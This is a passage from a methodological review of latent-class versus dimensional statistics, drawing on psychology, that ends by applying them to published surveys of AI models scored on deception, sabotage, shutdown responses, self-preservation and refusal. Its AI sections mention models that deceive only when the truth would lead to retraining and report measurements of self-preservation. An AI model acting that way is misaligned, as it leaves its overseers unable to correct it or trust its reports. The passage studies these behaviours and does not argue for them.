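Covariances use products of two scores, but products of three or four can distinguish structures that have the same covariances. The third cross-moment is the average, across all systems, of the product of three indicators' deviations from their means. For two classes it is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³, which is 0.768 when the base rate p is 20% and the difference d between the classes is 2. For a normal factor it is 0, because positive and negative products cancel out.

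But only a symmetric factor gives 0. Many behaviors are rare in most systems and common in a few, which would give a factor a long upper tail. With loadings of 0.8, a factor whose skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) is 1.5 also has a third cross-moment of 0.768. Fourth cross-moments can still tell the two apart:

| Structure | Covariance | Third cross-moment | Fourth cross-moment |
|---|---|---|---|
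| Class with base rate 20%, difference 2 | 0.64 | 0.768 | 1.33 |
| Class with base rate 50%, difference 1.6 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Normal factor, loadings 0.8 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.23 |
| Skewed factor (gamma distribution), loadings 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.768 | 2.61 |

Fourth moments depend heavily on a few extreme cases, so estimating them well takes a lot of data. They also differ from one skewed distribution to another, and nobody knows in advance which distribution a real factor follows.

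Lubke and Neale measured how much of this information remains in samples of realistic size. Their two-class data sets had ten indicators and about 200 cases per class. When the classes were 3 standard deviations apart, the true model had the lowest BIC in 97% of data sets. When they were 1.5 standard deviations apart, it never did, and the one-factor model had the lowest BIC on average.

They argue that a careful analyst could still have rejected the factor, because it accounted for only 2% to 23% of the variance in each indicator. But by the covariance equivalence, a real factor with small loadings would account for the same small shares, which weakens their argument.

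### Spurious classes and the replies

In 2003 Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran tested growth mixture models on simulated data. These models sort people into classes by how they change over time, for instance into children whose aggression rises and children whose aggression stays low. The samples of 200 and 600 came from a single population in which everyone followed the same kind of growth curve, but the scores were not normal. In one version they had a skewness of 1 and a kurtosis of 1, and in the other 1.5 and 6. (Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and a normal distribution has 0 on this scale.) A two-class model fitted these data well, and the usual fit statistics could not distinguish between two normal classes and one skewed population.

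A mixture of normal curves can approximate almost any smooth distribution. For example, a large class near the bottom of the scale and a small, spread-out class higher up can together closely approximate a long tail. Analysts sometimes use mixtures for this purpose without believing that the classes are real. Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe how the classes in a trajectory model can approximate a continuous distribution, much as the bars of a histogram approximate a curve. The class averages set the positions of the bars, and the class sizes set their heights. But researchers often want to interpret such classes as literal subpopulations.

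Muthén agreed that BIC cannot separate the two explanations but argued that other checks can. The two-class model considerably underestimated the skewness and kurtosis in Bauer and Curran's data, and two normal classes seldom produce that much of either. In a simulated example with class averages 2 standard deviations apart, skewness did not exceed 0.27. Muthén and Tihomir Asparouhov therefore devised a test that compares the skewness and kurtosis implied by a fitted mixture with those in the data. With 600 cases, the test rejected the false two-class model essentially every time. With 200 cases, the skewness part rejected it 67% to 77% of the time, and the kurtosis part 8% to 23%.

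This works better for the strongly skewed cases than for the mild ones. When the single population had a skewness of only 0.1 and a kurtosis of 0.5, even a sample of 600 was too small to reject two classes reliably. But Muthén reported that in these mild cases the false classes did not distort the estimated effects of other variables.

Bauer's later paper, *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008), takes the criticism further. It argues that in many applications there are probably no taxa to find, and that the classes approximate continuous differences between people. Bauer allowed that the approximation could sometimes be useful.

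Another response is to stop assuming that scores within each class are normally distributed. Muthén and Asparouhov (2015) let them follow a skew-t distribution, which can be lopsided and have heavy tails. In one of their examples, a single skew-t class needed four parameters, for the mean, variance, skewness and heaviness of the tails. Three normal classes needed eight and fitted only slightly better. Analysts can therefore compare a model of one skewed population directly with a model of several normal ones. But a distribution flexible enough to fit a long tail can also fit the scores of a small, real class in that tail, so the analysis can miss the class.

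### Models with both classes and factors

Factor mixture models allow classes and dimensions at once. Within class k,

y = νₖ + Λₖη + ε

where Λₖ is the matrix of loadings and η may have its own mean and spread in each class. With one class this is an ordinary factor model. With several classes and no variation in η, it is a latent profile model. In between are classes whose members also differ in severity, as carriers of a virus do.

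The analyst has to decide which quantities may differ between classes. If intercepts and loadings are the same across classes, the classes are groups at different positions on one shared scale. If either differs, the same score can mean different things in different classes. Classes that differ only in position are harder to detect. Lubke and Neale simulated two classes, 3 standard deviations apart, that differed only in their average on a shared factor, and the two-class factor model had the lowest BIC in 2% of data sets. When the classes also had their own intercepts, it had the lowest BIC in 100%.

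The failure comes partly from the two-class model's specification, which estimated separate loadings and residual variances for each class although the true values were the same. The model therefore had 21 more parameters than a single-factor model, which added 126 points to its BIC penalty, while the better fit offset only about 79. Constraining those values to be equal across classes would have made the penalty much smaller. An analyst who suspects that dangerous systems are simply higher on the same scale should therefore include the constrained version.

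Sample size matters as much as separation. In the version with separate intercepts and classes 3 standard deviations apart, BIC led to the correct model in 18% of data sets with 25 cases per class, 57% with 50 and 88% with 75. At 1.5 standard deviations, it did so in only 10% of data sets, even with 1,000 cases per class. With those samples, the Akaike information criterion, which adds a fixed penalty of 2 points per parameter, led to the correct model every time. But on data from a single factor, it did so only 33% of the time, compared with 93% for BIC, because it often favored an unnecessary second factor or class.

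Rare classes are harder to detect. With two equally common classes 1.5 standard deviations apart and 200 cases in each, the Lo–Mendell–Rubin test supported a second class every time. When one class made up only 10% of the population, the test supported a second class in 5% of data sets, which is no higher than its expected false-positive rate. In a survey of sixty AI systems, a class that made up 10% of the population would have about six members.

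*Heterogeneity of borderline personality disorder symptoms in help-seeking adolescents* describes two studies of the disorder that used factor mixture models and reached different conclusions. Conway and colleagues studied 700 community adults at risk because of high rates of depression among their mothers, and found that a single continuum fitted best. Hallquist and Pilkonis studied 362 adults and found a class with symptoms and a class without, plus a factor for severity. Their sample combined clinical and nonclinical participants, a practice that produced false taxa in simulations by Toffalini and colleagues, so the difference in recruitment could explain at least some of the disagreement.

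In 2010 Katherine Masyn, Craig Henderson and Paul Greenbaum arranged these models along what they called a dimensional–categorical spectrum, using delinquency as their example. The factor model is at the dimensional end. Every adolescent has a position on a smooth scale of delinquency, and a higher position means a higher chance of theft, fighting and vandalism alike. The next model keeps the scale, but adolescents' positions on it need not follow a bell curve and may bunch at a few points, such as hardly, moderately and severely delinquent. Factor mixture models come next. Their classes may have different habits, with one inclined to theft and another to violence, and each class includes milder and more serious offenders. The latent class model is at the categorical end, and in it all members of a class have the same probability of each offense.

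The word "class" can mislead, as the bunched version shows, because three classes that run from mild to severe on every offense may be only three points on a scale. If members of one class steal more but fight less than members of another, the classes are harder to reduce to a single dimension, although two factors could still produce them.

Since the models lie on a spectrum, it makes sense to fit several of them, not just the two at the ends. Wendt, Wright and colleagues (2019) did so in *The Latent Structure of Interpersonal Problems*, with four samples of between 491 and 5,400 people. Their candidates included models with normally distributed factors, models with t-distributed factors, semiparametric models that combine scales with groups, and purely categorical models. The review *Kinds versus continua* adds grade-of-membership models, in which a case can belong partly to several classes.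 These would suit Carlsmith's mixed motives, since a system could be 70% reward seeker and 30% schemer. Using them also means accepting most of the case for dimensions, because degree of membership is continuous.

### What a lower BIC means

A difference in BIC roughly measures the relative odds of two models. If one model's BIC is 10 points lower than another's, the data are about 150 times as probable under the first, given fairly vague prior assumptions about the parameters. But both models may be wrong. Lubke and Neale's single-factor data contained no classes, yet the three-class model's BIC was 217 points better than the two-class model's, which is overwhelming support by that standard.

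If a three-class model has a lower BIC than a two-class model, an analyst may conclude that three classes summarize the data better than two. To draw conclusions about categories and dimensions, the analyst must also fit a factor model. A class model that outperforms a normal factor model provides evidence only against a normally distributed factor, so the comparison should also include skewed factors and factor mixtures. The case for classes is fairly strong when a class model outperforms all of these by a wide margin and in more than one sample.

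When classes are only modestly separated or there are few cases, a factor model may have the lowest BIC simply because it has fewer parameters, as it did in Lubke and Neale's two-class data. In that case, the result supports using a dimension to summarize the scores, but is only weak evidence against the existence of a small class. One check is to simulate data with a class of the size and separation that would matter in practice, and see how often the same analysis finds it.

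More data does not always help. When Lubke and Neale fitted only class models to data with two classes and a factor, they accepted more classes as the sample grew, reaching four with 1,000 cases per class. Larger samples make small departures from an assumption detectable, and a class model can account for them only by adding classes. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, so including many versions of one AI system would inflate the apparent support for a cluster.

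For these reasons Muthén gives great weight to evidence from outside the model, such as causes that should predict class membership and consequences that should follow from it. If the classes do not differ on variables that theory says should separate them, the case for them lacks an important part. But such differences are not enough to show that the classes are real. Muthén concedes that if the risk of a later outcome rises along a single continuum, a false split into high and low classes will also predict that outcome.

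A more demanding check applies the homogeneity criterion to a new test. If a class's highest scorers do worse on the new test than its other members, and this trend continues smoothly across the class boundary, the boundary is probably arbitrary. Muthén points out that a mixture model gives useful cutpoints for classification even when a single continuum fits equally well.

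## Meehl's taxometric tests and what they have found in people

Paul Meehl's taxometric methods test for a class without fitting a full statistical model to the data. He developed them to check his suspicion, proposed in 1962, that some people belong to a distinct class with a raised risk of schizophrenia. He estimated that this class includes about one in ten people. Their personality pattern, called schizotypy, includes odd beliefs, strange perceptual experiences and little pleasure in company. Most of them would never develop schizophrenia, so psychiatrists could not identify the class by waiting to see who fell ill, and no symptom or laboratory test identified its members with certainty.

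Researchers therefore had no group of confirmed members to check a questionnaire against, so they had to infer from several imperfect indicators whether the class existed, how large it was and who belonged to it. Ruscio and Wang recount that Meehl and his colleagues began to set out methods for this in technical reports in the 1960s.

Meehl relied on agreement between procedures, rather than significance tests, as evidence that a class exists. Any one procedure can mislead by chance or because of a quirk in the data, but procedures that use different mathematics are less likely to go wrong in the same way. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the analysis in other populations and with other measures. Meehl's school expected the procedures to agree on the size of the class as well as its existence, but later simulations showed that agreement on size is a poor guide to whether the class exists.

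### MAXCOV

MAXCOV, short for maximum covariance, was the first of these procedures. It needs three indicators, which for schizotypy could be scores for odd beliefs, perceptual distortions and social withdrawal. The analyst sorts people by one score, say odd beliefs, and divides them into slices from lowest to highest. Within each slice, the analyst then computes the covariance of the other two scores:

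cov(y, z) = q(1 − q)D_y D_z + qC_t + (1 − q)C_c

Here q is the share of people in the slice who belong to the taxon. D_y and D_z are the differences between the taxon's and the complement's average scores on y and z, and C_t and C_c are the covariances within each group. If the scores are uncorrelated within each group, only the first term remains. That term is zero when a slice contains only one group and largest when it contains equal numbers of both.

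Consider a taxon that makes up 10% of the population, whose members score 2 units higher on all three indicators. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, and the complement's average is 0. The covariance then rises and falls along the scale of odd beliefs:

| Odd-beliefs score | Share of slice in taxon | Covariance of the other two scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.36 |
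| 2.1 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.09 |

A normally distributed factor can produce the same covariance of 0.36 across the whole population, but the covariance is then about 0.26 in every slice. Two classes and one factor are equivalent only for covariances computed across the whole population, so MAXCOV can distinguish them by computing covariances within slices.

The peak also lets researchers estimate the taxon's size. Since q is one half there, the product of the two differences is four times the peak, or 4 in this example. A slice with a covariance of 0.36 must therefore contain either 10% or 90% taxon members, depending on which side of the peak it lies. Adding up the estimated members in every slice and dividing by the sample size gives the estimated base rate.

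In practice, the right-hand side of the peak may be missing. Fewer than 2% of people in this example score above 3 on odd beliefs, which is about five people in a sample of 300. The analyst would see a curve that rises toward the right and stops. A skewed dimension can produce the same curve, so MAXCOV results are least clear for rare classes, the kind Meehl was looking for.

Real indicators also covary within groups. If they covary equally in the taxon and the complement, the whole curve moves up and keeps its peak. Meehl considered within-group correlations of up to about 0.3 acceptable, and thought higher ones might be acceptable if they were similar in both groups.

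### MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode

MAMBAC stands for "mean above minus below a cut" and needs only two indicators. The analyst sorts people by their scores on one indicator, makes a cut, and subtracts the second indicator's average below the cut from its average above. Repeating this at many cuts gives a curve. If people fall into two groups, the curve peaks at the cut that best separates them, but if they differ only by degree, it is lowest in the middle.

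With two equally large groups 2 units apart, the difference is about 1.37 when the cut is at the midpoint between them and 1.07 when it is 2 units to either side. A normal factor with the same overall covariance gives 1.13 at the midpoint and 1.43 at the outer cuts. The two curves have similar heights but bend in opposite directions.

MAXEIG extends MAXCOV to more indicators. It uses slices, called windows, that typically overlap by 90%. It also replaces the covariance of two indicators with an eigenvalue, a single number that summarizes how strongly all the remaining indicators vary together. If three remaining indicators all have a covariance of 1.0 with each other, the eigenvalue is 2.0. MAXEIG and MAXCOV give such similar results that agreement between them adds little evidence, so analysts now choose one or the other.

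L-Mode, or latent mode, analyzes the whole sample without dividing it. The analyst runs a factor analysis, estimates each person's position on the main factor, and checks whether the distribution of positions has one hump or two. This works better than plotting a single indicator because combining indicators moves the groups further apart. If two groups differ by 2 standard deviations on each of four indicators, and the indicators are uncorrelated within each group, the groups differ by 4 standard deviations on the total. The gap between their averages quadruples, while the spread within each group only doubles.

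### Simulated comparison data and the CCFI

For decades, researchers judged the curves by eye, comparing them with textbook examples based on normally distributed data. Real symptom scores are usually skewed, because most people have few symptoms, and skew can make a dimension look like a small taxon. Stretching the vertical axis can also make a slight bump look like a peak.

In 2007 John Ruscio and two colleagues introduced a remedy that shows what each structure would look like in data with the same defects. The analyst provisionally divides the cases into two groups, using a diagnosis, a cutoff or an estimated base rate. A program then creates two large artificial populations, typically of 100,000 cases each. One has two groups and the other varies only along dimensions, but both reproduce the skew and correlations of the real data. The program draws perhaps 100 samples from each population,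 all the size of the real sample, and runs the same taxometric procedure on every one.

The comparison curve fit index, or CCFI, measures which set of simulated curves the real curve is closer to:

CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat)

FitDim is the root mean square distance between the real curve and the average dimensional curve, and FitCat is the same for the categorical curve. Suppose the real curve has heights of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 at three points. The categorical simulations average 0.1, 1.0 and 0.5, so FitCat is 0.1. The dimensional simulations average 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so FitDim is 0.3. The CCFI is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75, which favors a taxon. Real analyses use far more points, often 50.

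An index value of 0.5 means that both structures fit equally well. Researchers commonly treat values from 0.45 to 0.55 as ambiguous, and more cautious ones use 0.40 to 0.60. They also average the index over several procedures, as a numerical version of Meehl's requirement that procedures agree. In a 2010 simulation study of 100,000 data sets, half of them categorical, the average fell outside the 0.45 to 0.55 range for about 95% of the data sets and identified the correct structure in 99.4% of those.

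The index measures only relative fit, however. Distances of 3 and 1 give the same 0.75 as distances of 0.3 and 0.1, even though neither structure fits well in the first case. A high value is evidence for two groups over the simulated dimension, but researchers still need to plot the curves to see whether either simulated curve resembles the data.

In a newer version, the analyst doesn't have to guess the base rate. The analyst repeats the comparison with assumed base rates from 2.5% to 97.5%, in steps of 2.5 points, and plots the resulting CCFIs as a profile. If there is a taxon, the profile should peak near its true base rate. A weighted average of these CCFIs distinguishes categories from dimensions somewhat better than a single CCFI.

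### What the data must look like

These accuracy figures apply only to suitable data. Ruscio and Wang give the following minimum requirements, and add that a shortfall on one may be acceptable if the data are especially good on others:

| Property | Recommended value |
|---|---|
| Total sample | At least 300 cases |
| Suspected taxon | At least 50 cases and 10% of the sample |
| Number of indicators | At least 2, or 3 for MAXEIG and L-Mode |
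| Possible values of each indicator | At least 4 ordered levels |
| Separation between groups on each indicator | At least 1.25 standard deviations |
| Correlation between indicators within each group | No more than 0.30 |

The sample size needed depends on how rare the taxon is. A taxon that makes up 10% of a sample of 300 has only 30 members, so finding one that rare takes at least 500 cases. Checking the requirements in the last two rows is also somewhat circular, because the analyst must assign cases to groups to measure the separation and within-group correlations before testing whether the groups exist.

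The limit on within-group correlation is also a problem when the members of a class vary in severity. That variation makes their symptoms correlate, so the data may exceed the limit because of the structure the analyst hopes to find.

### From many types to few

Nine of the first ten taxometric studies of personality supported a taxon, or type, including one for people who monitor how they come across to others and one for the hard-driving "Type A" personality. Such results became much rarer when researchers used simulated comparison data. By 2018, they had published 194 taxometric findings on personality in 102 articles. Of the 92 findings made without simulated comparisons, 60 favored a type. Only 4 of the other 102 findings did, and two of those concerned sexual orientation, which psychologists seldom count as personality.

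A change of topic could explain part of this gap, but the gap also appears within single topics. All 11 early findings on anxiety sensitivity, the fear of anxiety symptoms, supported a taxon, but none of the 9 findings that used simulated comparisons did. Because the newer method is not systematically biased toward either structure in simulations, the most likely explanation is that the early studies were biased toward types.

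Haslam, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Dimensions over categories*, found the same pattern across psychology and psychiatry. Of the 317 findings they combined that used the CCFI, about 76% were clearly dimensional, 17% clearly categorical and 8% ambiguous, and the overall CCFI estimate was 0.40. Among 185 findings that did not use the CCFI, 58% favored a taxon. The difference remained large after they controlled for topic.

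Mental disorders were no more categorical than normal traits. The average index was 0.42 for disorders and 0.36 for normal traits, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of the 17 subject areas gave clear overall support for taxa.

Some individual conditions did better. Haslam and colleagues looked for taxa that different research groups had replicated and that most of the relevant findings supported. Alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder (repeated outbursts of anger), problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia met both criteria. So did biological sex, which suggests that the method can detect a real class. The criteria were lenient, though. Most of the seven taxa had been replicated only once, and for pedophilia, four findings supported a taxon and three did not.

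Meehl set out to find a schizotypy taxon, but findings that used the CCFI have rarely supported one. Only one of 11 did, compared with 29 of the 33 findings that did not use it. Estimates of the taxon's size had also ranged from less than 5% to more than 30% of ordinary samples. Haslam and colleagues concluded that schizotypy is probably a dimension.

A low rate of taxa could also mean that the newer method misses them, especially rare ones. Haslam and colleagues replied that larger samples should reveal more rare taxa, but the CCFIs from those samples were, if anything, slightly lower. They also argued that a taxon too rare to see in the community should appear in clinical samples, since patients are far more likely than the general public to have a disorder. Yet for mental disorders the average CCFI was 0.40 in clinical samples and 0.41 in community ones. These results make a general bias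 unlikely, but the method could still have missed a taxon in any one condition, since most conditions have had only a few studies.

### Psychopathy, autism and gaming

Psychopathy looked like a good candidate for a taxon. Researchers had linked it to specific differences in the brain and in how people process fear, and courts were using a checklist with a conventional cutoff of 30 out of 40. In 1994 Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Vernon Quinsey reported a taxon among 653 patients at a maximum-security institution, and later studies of boys and adolescents appeared to confirm the finding.

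Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, found faults in all of these studies. One study mixed schoolchildren with young people referred for severe problems, then added 60 juvenile offenders to improve the chance of detecting a taxon. Another relied on a fit statistic that distinguishes poorly between categorical and dimensional structures. Harris and his colleagues rated patients only from their files, which tend to focus on the worst offenses, and their apparently peaked curve would look flat if the vertical axis covered a wider range.

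Their own study used checklist ratings of 4,865 male prisoners in Canada and the United States, based on interviews and files. At the usual cutoff, 927 of the men counted as psychopaths, far more than the minimum the test needs for a suspected taxon. Callousness and impulsive antisocial behavior, the two main components of psychopathy, came out as dimensional both separately and combined. The cutoff may still help predict reoffending, but on this evidence a man with 31 points differs from one with 29 only in degree. *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* reports the same structure for a related trait in younger people.

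For autism, by contrast, the results suggest a type. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* (James, Dubey and colleagues, 2016) analyzed questionnaire responses from 1,139 adults. The CCFI was 0.86 for MAMBAC and above 0.6 for MAXCOV, MAXEIG and L-Mode. But MAMBAC put about 36% of the sample in the taxon, while the other procedures put about 15% there. The participants were mostly students and internet users, some recruited through online autism forums, so the sample may have overrepresented people with high scores.

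In *Categorical versus dimensional structure of autism spectrum disorder*, Frazier, Chetcuti and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out the possibility that raters create the categories. Clinicians may compare each child with a mental picture of autism, and parents may answer according to a diagnosis they already know. So the team added eye tracking, which records where a child looks in social scenes. They built ten sets of indicators from gaze, clinical observation and parents' reports, with 512 to 16,755 participants per set. Nine sets gave an average CCFI of at least 0.55. The main gaze set reached 0.63, and the best parent-report sets reached 0.75.

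This is the strongest case on record for a psychological taxon, because such different measures lead to the same conclusion. Two features weaken it. The team built the main gaze indicators by combining eye movements in whatever way best predicted an autism diagnosis, although the raw measurements gave similar results. And three ways of scoring one parent questionnaire put 37%, 54% and 84% of the same participants in the taxon. This disagreement is weak evidence against a taxon, but it leaves open who would belong to it.

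The larger doubt is about sampling. Toffalini and colleagues found that many studies supporting an autism taxon, including James and colleagues', risked creating one by merging groups recruited separately. Frazier and colleagues also merged seven samples, but argued that this was unlikely to explain their result because the comparison group included children with other developmental disorders. Haslam and colleagues found no overall link between merged samples and higher CCFIs. Merging evidently does not always create a taxon, but the simulations show that it can, so a large study that recruits everyone in the same way would be more convincing than another combination of existing samples.

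Kliem, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys*, avoided that problem by drawing school classes at random in the German state of Lower Saxony. They analyzed questionnaires from 36,630 ninth-grade students. Their nine indicators matched the nine official American criteria for gaming disorder, such as withdrawal symptoms and lying about time spent playing. They used MAMBAC, MAXEIG and L-Mode and repeated the comparisons across all 39 assumed base rates. The average CCFI was 0.31 with these indicators and 0.18 with a shorter set based on the international criteria. Values were lower for boys than for girls, but all were below 0.5.

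Even this careful study missed one requirement, because the nine indicators had an average correlation of 0.42 among students without the disorder, above the limit of 0.30. Kliem and colleagues replied that such correlations may be a sign of a dimension. That is reasonable, but the correlations would also be expected if a class existed and severity varied within it. The study's result therefore counts strongly against two uniform groups, but less strongly against a class with varying severity. It may also not hold for patients in treatment, whom a school survey would seldom reach.

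### Classes that taxometric tests can miss

Hidegkuti and De Boeck compared taxometric tests with DIMCAT, short for Dimension/Category, the method of comparing item response models that uses De Boeck, Wilson and Acton's two criteria. The simulated data imitated a questionnaire with eleven items and four possible answers to each. There were 400 respondents and 20 data sets for each structure. These are the percentages of data sets in which each method identified the structure correctly:

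| True structure | MAXCOV (CCFI) | MAMBAC (CCFI) | DIMCAT (BIC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dimension | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Classes that differ in amount, uniform within | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| Classes that differ in amount, with severity varying within | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Classes that differ only in pattern, uniform within | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| Classes that differ only in pattern, with severity varying within | 5 | 0 | 100 |

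The taxometric tests did well when there were no classes, or when there were two uniform groups at different points on one scale. When severity also varied within the groups, nearly every method failed, including DIMCAT. Those groups were 2 standard deviations apart, which was too close to produce two peaks. When the researchers doubled the distance, DIMCAT was right every time, and MAXCOV and L-Mode gave clear graphs.

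Groups that differed only in pattern had the same average level of symptoms but tended to have different symptoms. Each item had only four possible answers, so the analysts sorted respondents by their total on the remaining items. This sorting does not separate two groups with the same average total. L-Mode, which does not sort people, usually showed two humps for these groups.

DIMCAT had an advantage here because its own model had generated the data. Hidegkuti and De Boeck therefore also used data sets that Meehl and Leslie Yonce had created to validate taxometric methods, with four continuous indicators. The CCFI for MAXCOV was correct in 84% to 100% of categorical data sets, depending on the conditions, and in 72% to 100% of dimensional ones. DIMCAT, judged by BIC, was correct in at least 96% of both kinds. But these data were unusually clean, with no skew, so they do not show how accurate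 either method is on typical symptom scores.

The comparison also showed that older rules for interpreting taxometric results were unreliable. Under one rule, researchers accepted a taxon only if estimates of its size varied little from one analysis to the next. This led to a dimensional verdict for practically every data set, whatever its true structure. The goodness of fit index, which had been used as evidence for one of the psychopathy taxa, wrongly indicated a taxon in most of Meehl and Yonce's dimensional data.

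Some of these failures follow from what taxometrics was designed to test. Niels Waller and Meehl wrote that the choice is between a taxon plus dimensions and dimensions alone, and the tests assume that any taxon lies at one end of a shared scale. They also cannot show whether there are three or more groups. A "dimensional" result therefore means there is no sign of two well-separated groups on a shared scale. It is weaker evidence against a group whose members misbehave no more than others overall but do so in different circumstances.

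### What carries over to AI systems

Taxometric studies of people have produced about five dimensional findings for every categorical one, but that ratio is not a reasonable starting estimate for AI. Personality probably varies smoothly because it reflects very many genetic and environmental influences, each with a small effect, and every person receives a different combination. A few companies build most AI systems, often by modifying an earlier one, and a single training decision can affect every system later built from the same model. Causes that are either present or absent may therefore be more common in AI than in people. Companies may also train their systems so similarly that the systems vary little, whether by type or by degree.

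Apart from autism, most of the candidate taxa in psychology involve specific behaviors or preferences, such as drinking, gambling and outbursts of anger. Haslam and colleagues speculated that people may acquire such conditions through distinct paths of learning, in which a strongly rewarding behavior draws some of them into a separate group. Meehl had earlier called classes of this kind "environment-mold taxa". Training rewards AI systems too, so something similar could happen to them. But the speculation is based on findings about a handful of human conditions, and those findings have had little replication.

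The lessons about method carry over better, because they concern statistics rather than biology. Skewed scores helped make dimensions look like types in early personality research, and scores for misbehavior are likely to be skewed too. Anyone who infers a type of misaligned AI from the shape of a curve should therefore show the curve that a dimension with the same skew would produce. A test designed for groups that differ in how much of a trait they have could also miss systems that deceive only when the truth would lead to retraining.

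Guay and colleagues argued that researchers should not search for a taxon without prior evidence of a specific cause. Psychologists usually have to rely on correlations with genes or brain activity for such evidence, because they cannot raise the same child twice or give someone a disorder. AI developers can repeat a training run with one change, or give a model a hidden objective, and then measure how the model's behavior differs.

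## What surveys of many released AI models show

Models that companies have already released are the easiest AI systems to study. In 2026 several research groups tested between 18 and 192 of these models and studied how their scores vary together, but none tested whether the models form types. Searches of preprint servers and the web in December 2026 found no taxometric, latent class or latent profile study of AI misbehavior. The nearest match, *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026), sorts imaginary people, not AI systems, by how they use digital content.

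The surveys do say something about how many dimensions misbehavior has. Some of their published scores also count against certain kinds of class.

### One dimension or several

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single dimension. The study tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, including deception, sabotage and responses to shutdown. Many of the scenarios apply pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims experience at a startup accelerator to get the model to withdraw its criticism. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the model shows exactly the misbehavior being tested for) to 5 (exemplary).

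Petrova and Burden then ran a principal component analysis, which finds weighted totals of the 37 scores that capture as much of the variation among models as possible. The first total captured 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. Only the first exceeded what random data of the same size would usually produce. About 95% of the correlations between behaviors were positive, with an average of 0.54. Strategic deception had a loading of 0.963 on the first total, so a model's deception score nearly determines that total.

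Self-preservation was the exception, with a loading of −0.113. In Petrova and Burden's rubric, 5 is the best score on every behavior, so a negative loading should mean that better-aligned models did slightly worse on self-preservation. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as meaning that these models preserve themselves less. The sign probably doesn't matter, because with 24 models a correlation of −0.113 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.49 to 0.30, which is compatible with no relationship or with a moderate one in either direction.

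The general factor may partly measure how capable a model is. Among the 19 models with a score on an index of general capabilities, the correlation between that score and the factor was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52% of the variance in the factor, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 78%.

The scores could also rise together without a common disposition, for two reasons. Petrova and Burden concede that developers may apply similar training to many behaviors at once. The judge may also tend to give a model credit on every test for making a good overall impression. The judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 scenarios, but the judge and the humans seldom agreed on which specific faults a model had shown.

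A larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), reached a different answer. It collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave every model one position per benchmark. It then ran a factor analysis of those positions for the 134 models that had a valid score on every question.

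One factor explained 47% of the variance but fitted badly. Its root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit that should be below about 0.08, was 0.32. Two factors explained 69% but still did not meet the usual standard for fit. Three factors explained 77% and met it, although one version of the test for the number of factors supported only two.

The first of the three factors is refusal strictness. Models that refuse more harmful requests also refuse more harmless requests that look dangerous. Correlations between the two kinds of benchmark, each scored so that higher is better, ranged from −0.67 to −0.77. The second factor, truthfulness, is almost unrelated to strictness. The third, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call contextual harm, rests on only two benchmarks and correlates with strictness at 0.65.

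The difference between the two studies may come from what they scored. Petrova and Burden's judge gave top marks only to replies that were both appropriate and helpful, so a model that refused everything would lose points throughout, and the trade-off between caution and helpfulness could not appear as a separate factor. The eight benchmarks score caution and helpfulness separately. They also include little on sabotage or resistance to correction, so their three factors cover a narrower set of behaviors, though in many more models.

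Even the tendency to refuse harmful requests may have more than one dimension. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined the answers of 81 AI models to 398 prompts from HarmBench, one of the eight benchmarks. They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted various item response models to the rest, and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 72%. A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text gave them 77%. Splitting the prompts into seven subject areas did only marginally better.

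The copyright prompts stand out because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorized the text in training. A model that never memorized it will pass without refusing anything. Removing these prompts shrank the advantage of separate dimensions, but the advantage remained in all five random splits of the data. This casts some doubt on the first step taken by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which assumed a single ability behind each benchmark.

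Together, these studies cast doubt on a single scale of misalignment, at least for refusals and truthfulness. The only evidence on deception, sabotage and resistance to correction comes from Petrova and Burden's study of 24 models. It supports a single scale, but it tested fewer models than behaviors, and Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the factor structure may not be stable.

### What a factor leaves open

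Factor analysis and item response models assume dimensions from the start, so these results concern only how many dimensions there are. If the 24 models fell into a good class and a bad one, the analysis would still return a general factor, because two classes and one factor can produce the same covariances. Likewise, the three factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found could reflect four classes. Nobody compared the factor models with class models, so the good fit of three factors is evidence against one or two factors, but not evidence for or against classes.

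Petrova and Burden's published scores allow one rough check for classes. The 24 overall scores run from 2.92 to 4.66 without an obvious break. The lack of a break would mean little for a score on one behavior, but each overall score averages 37 behaviors, and averaging separates classes more clearly, as it does in the L-Mode procedure. If two equally common, internally uniform classes produced the average correlation of 0.54, they would have to differ by about 2.2 standard deviations on each behavior, and therefore by about 13 on the average of all 37. The overall scores would then form two tight clusters, with a gap between them covering more than half of the range.

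The largest observed gap is 0.28 points, or 16% of the range. It separates five models, all from Anthropic or OpenAI, from the other 19. Chance and the shared methods of the two companies are enough to explain a gap of that size. So the general factor does not come from two uniform classes.

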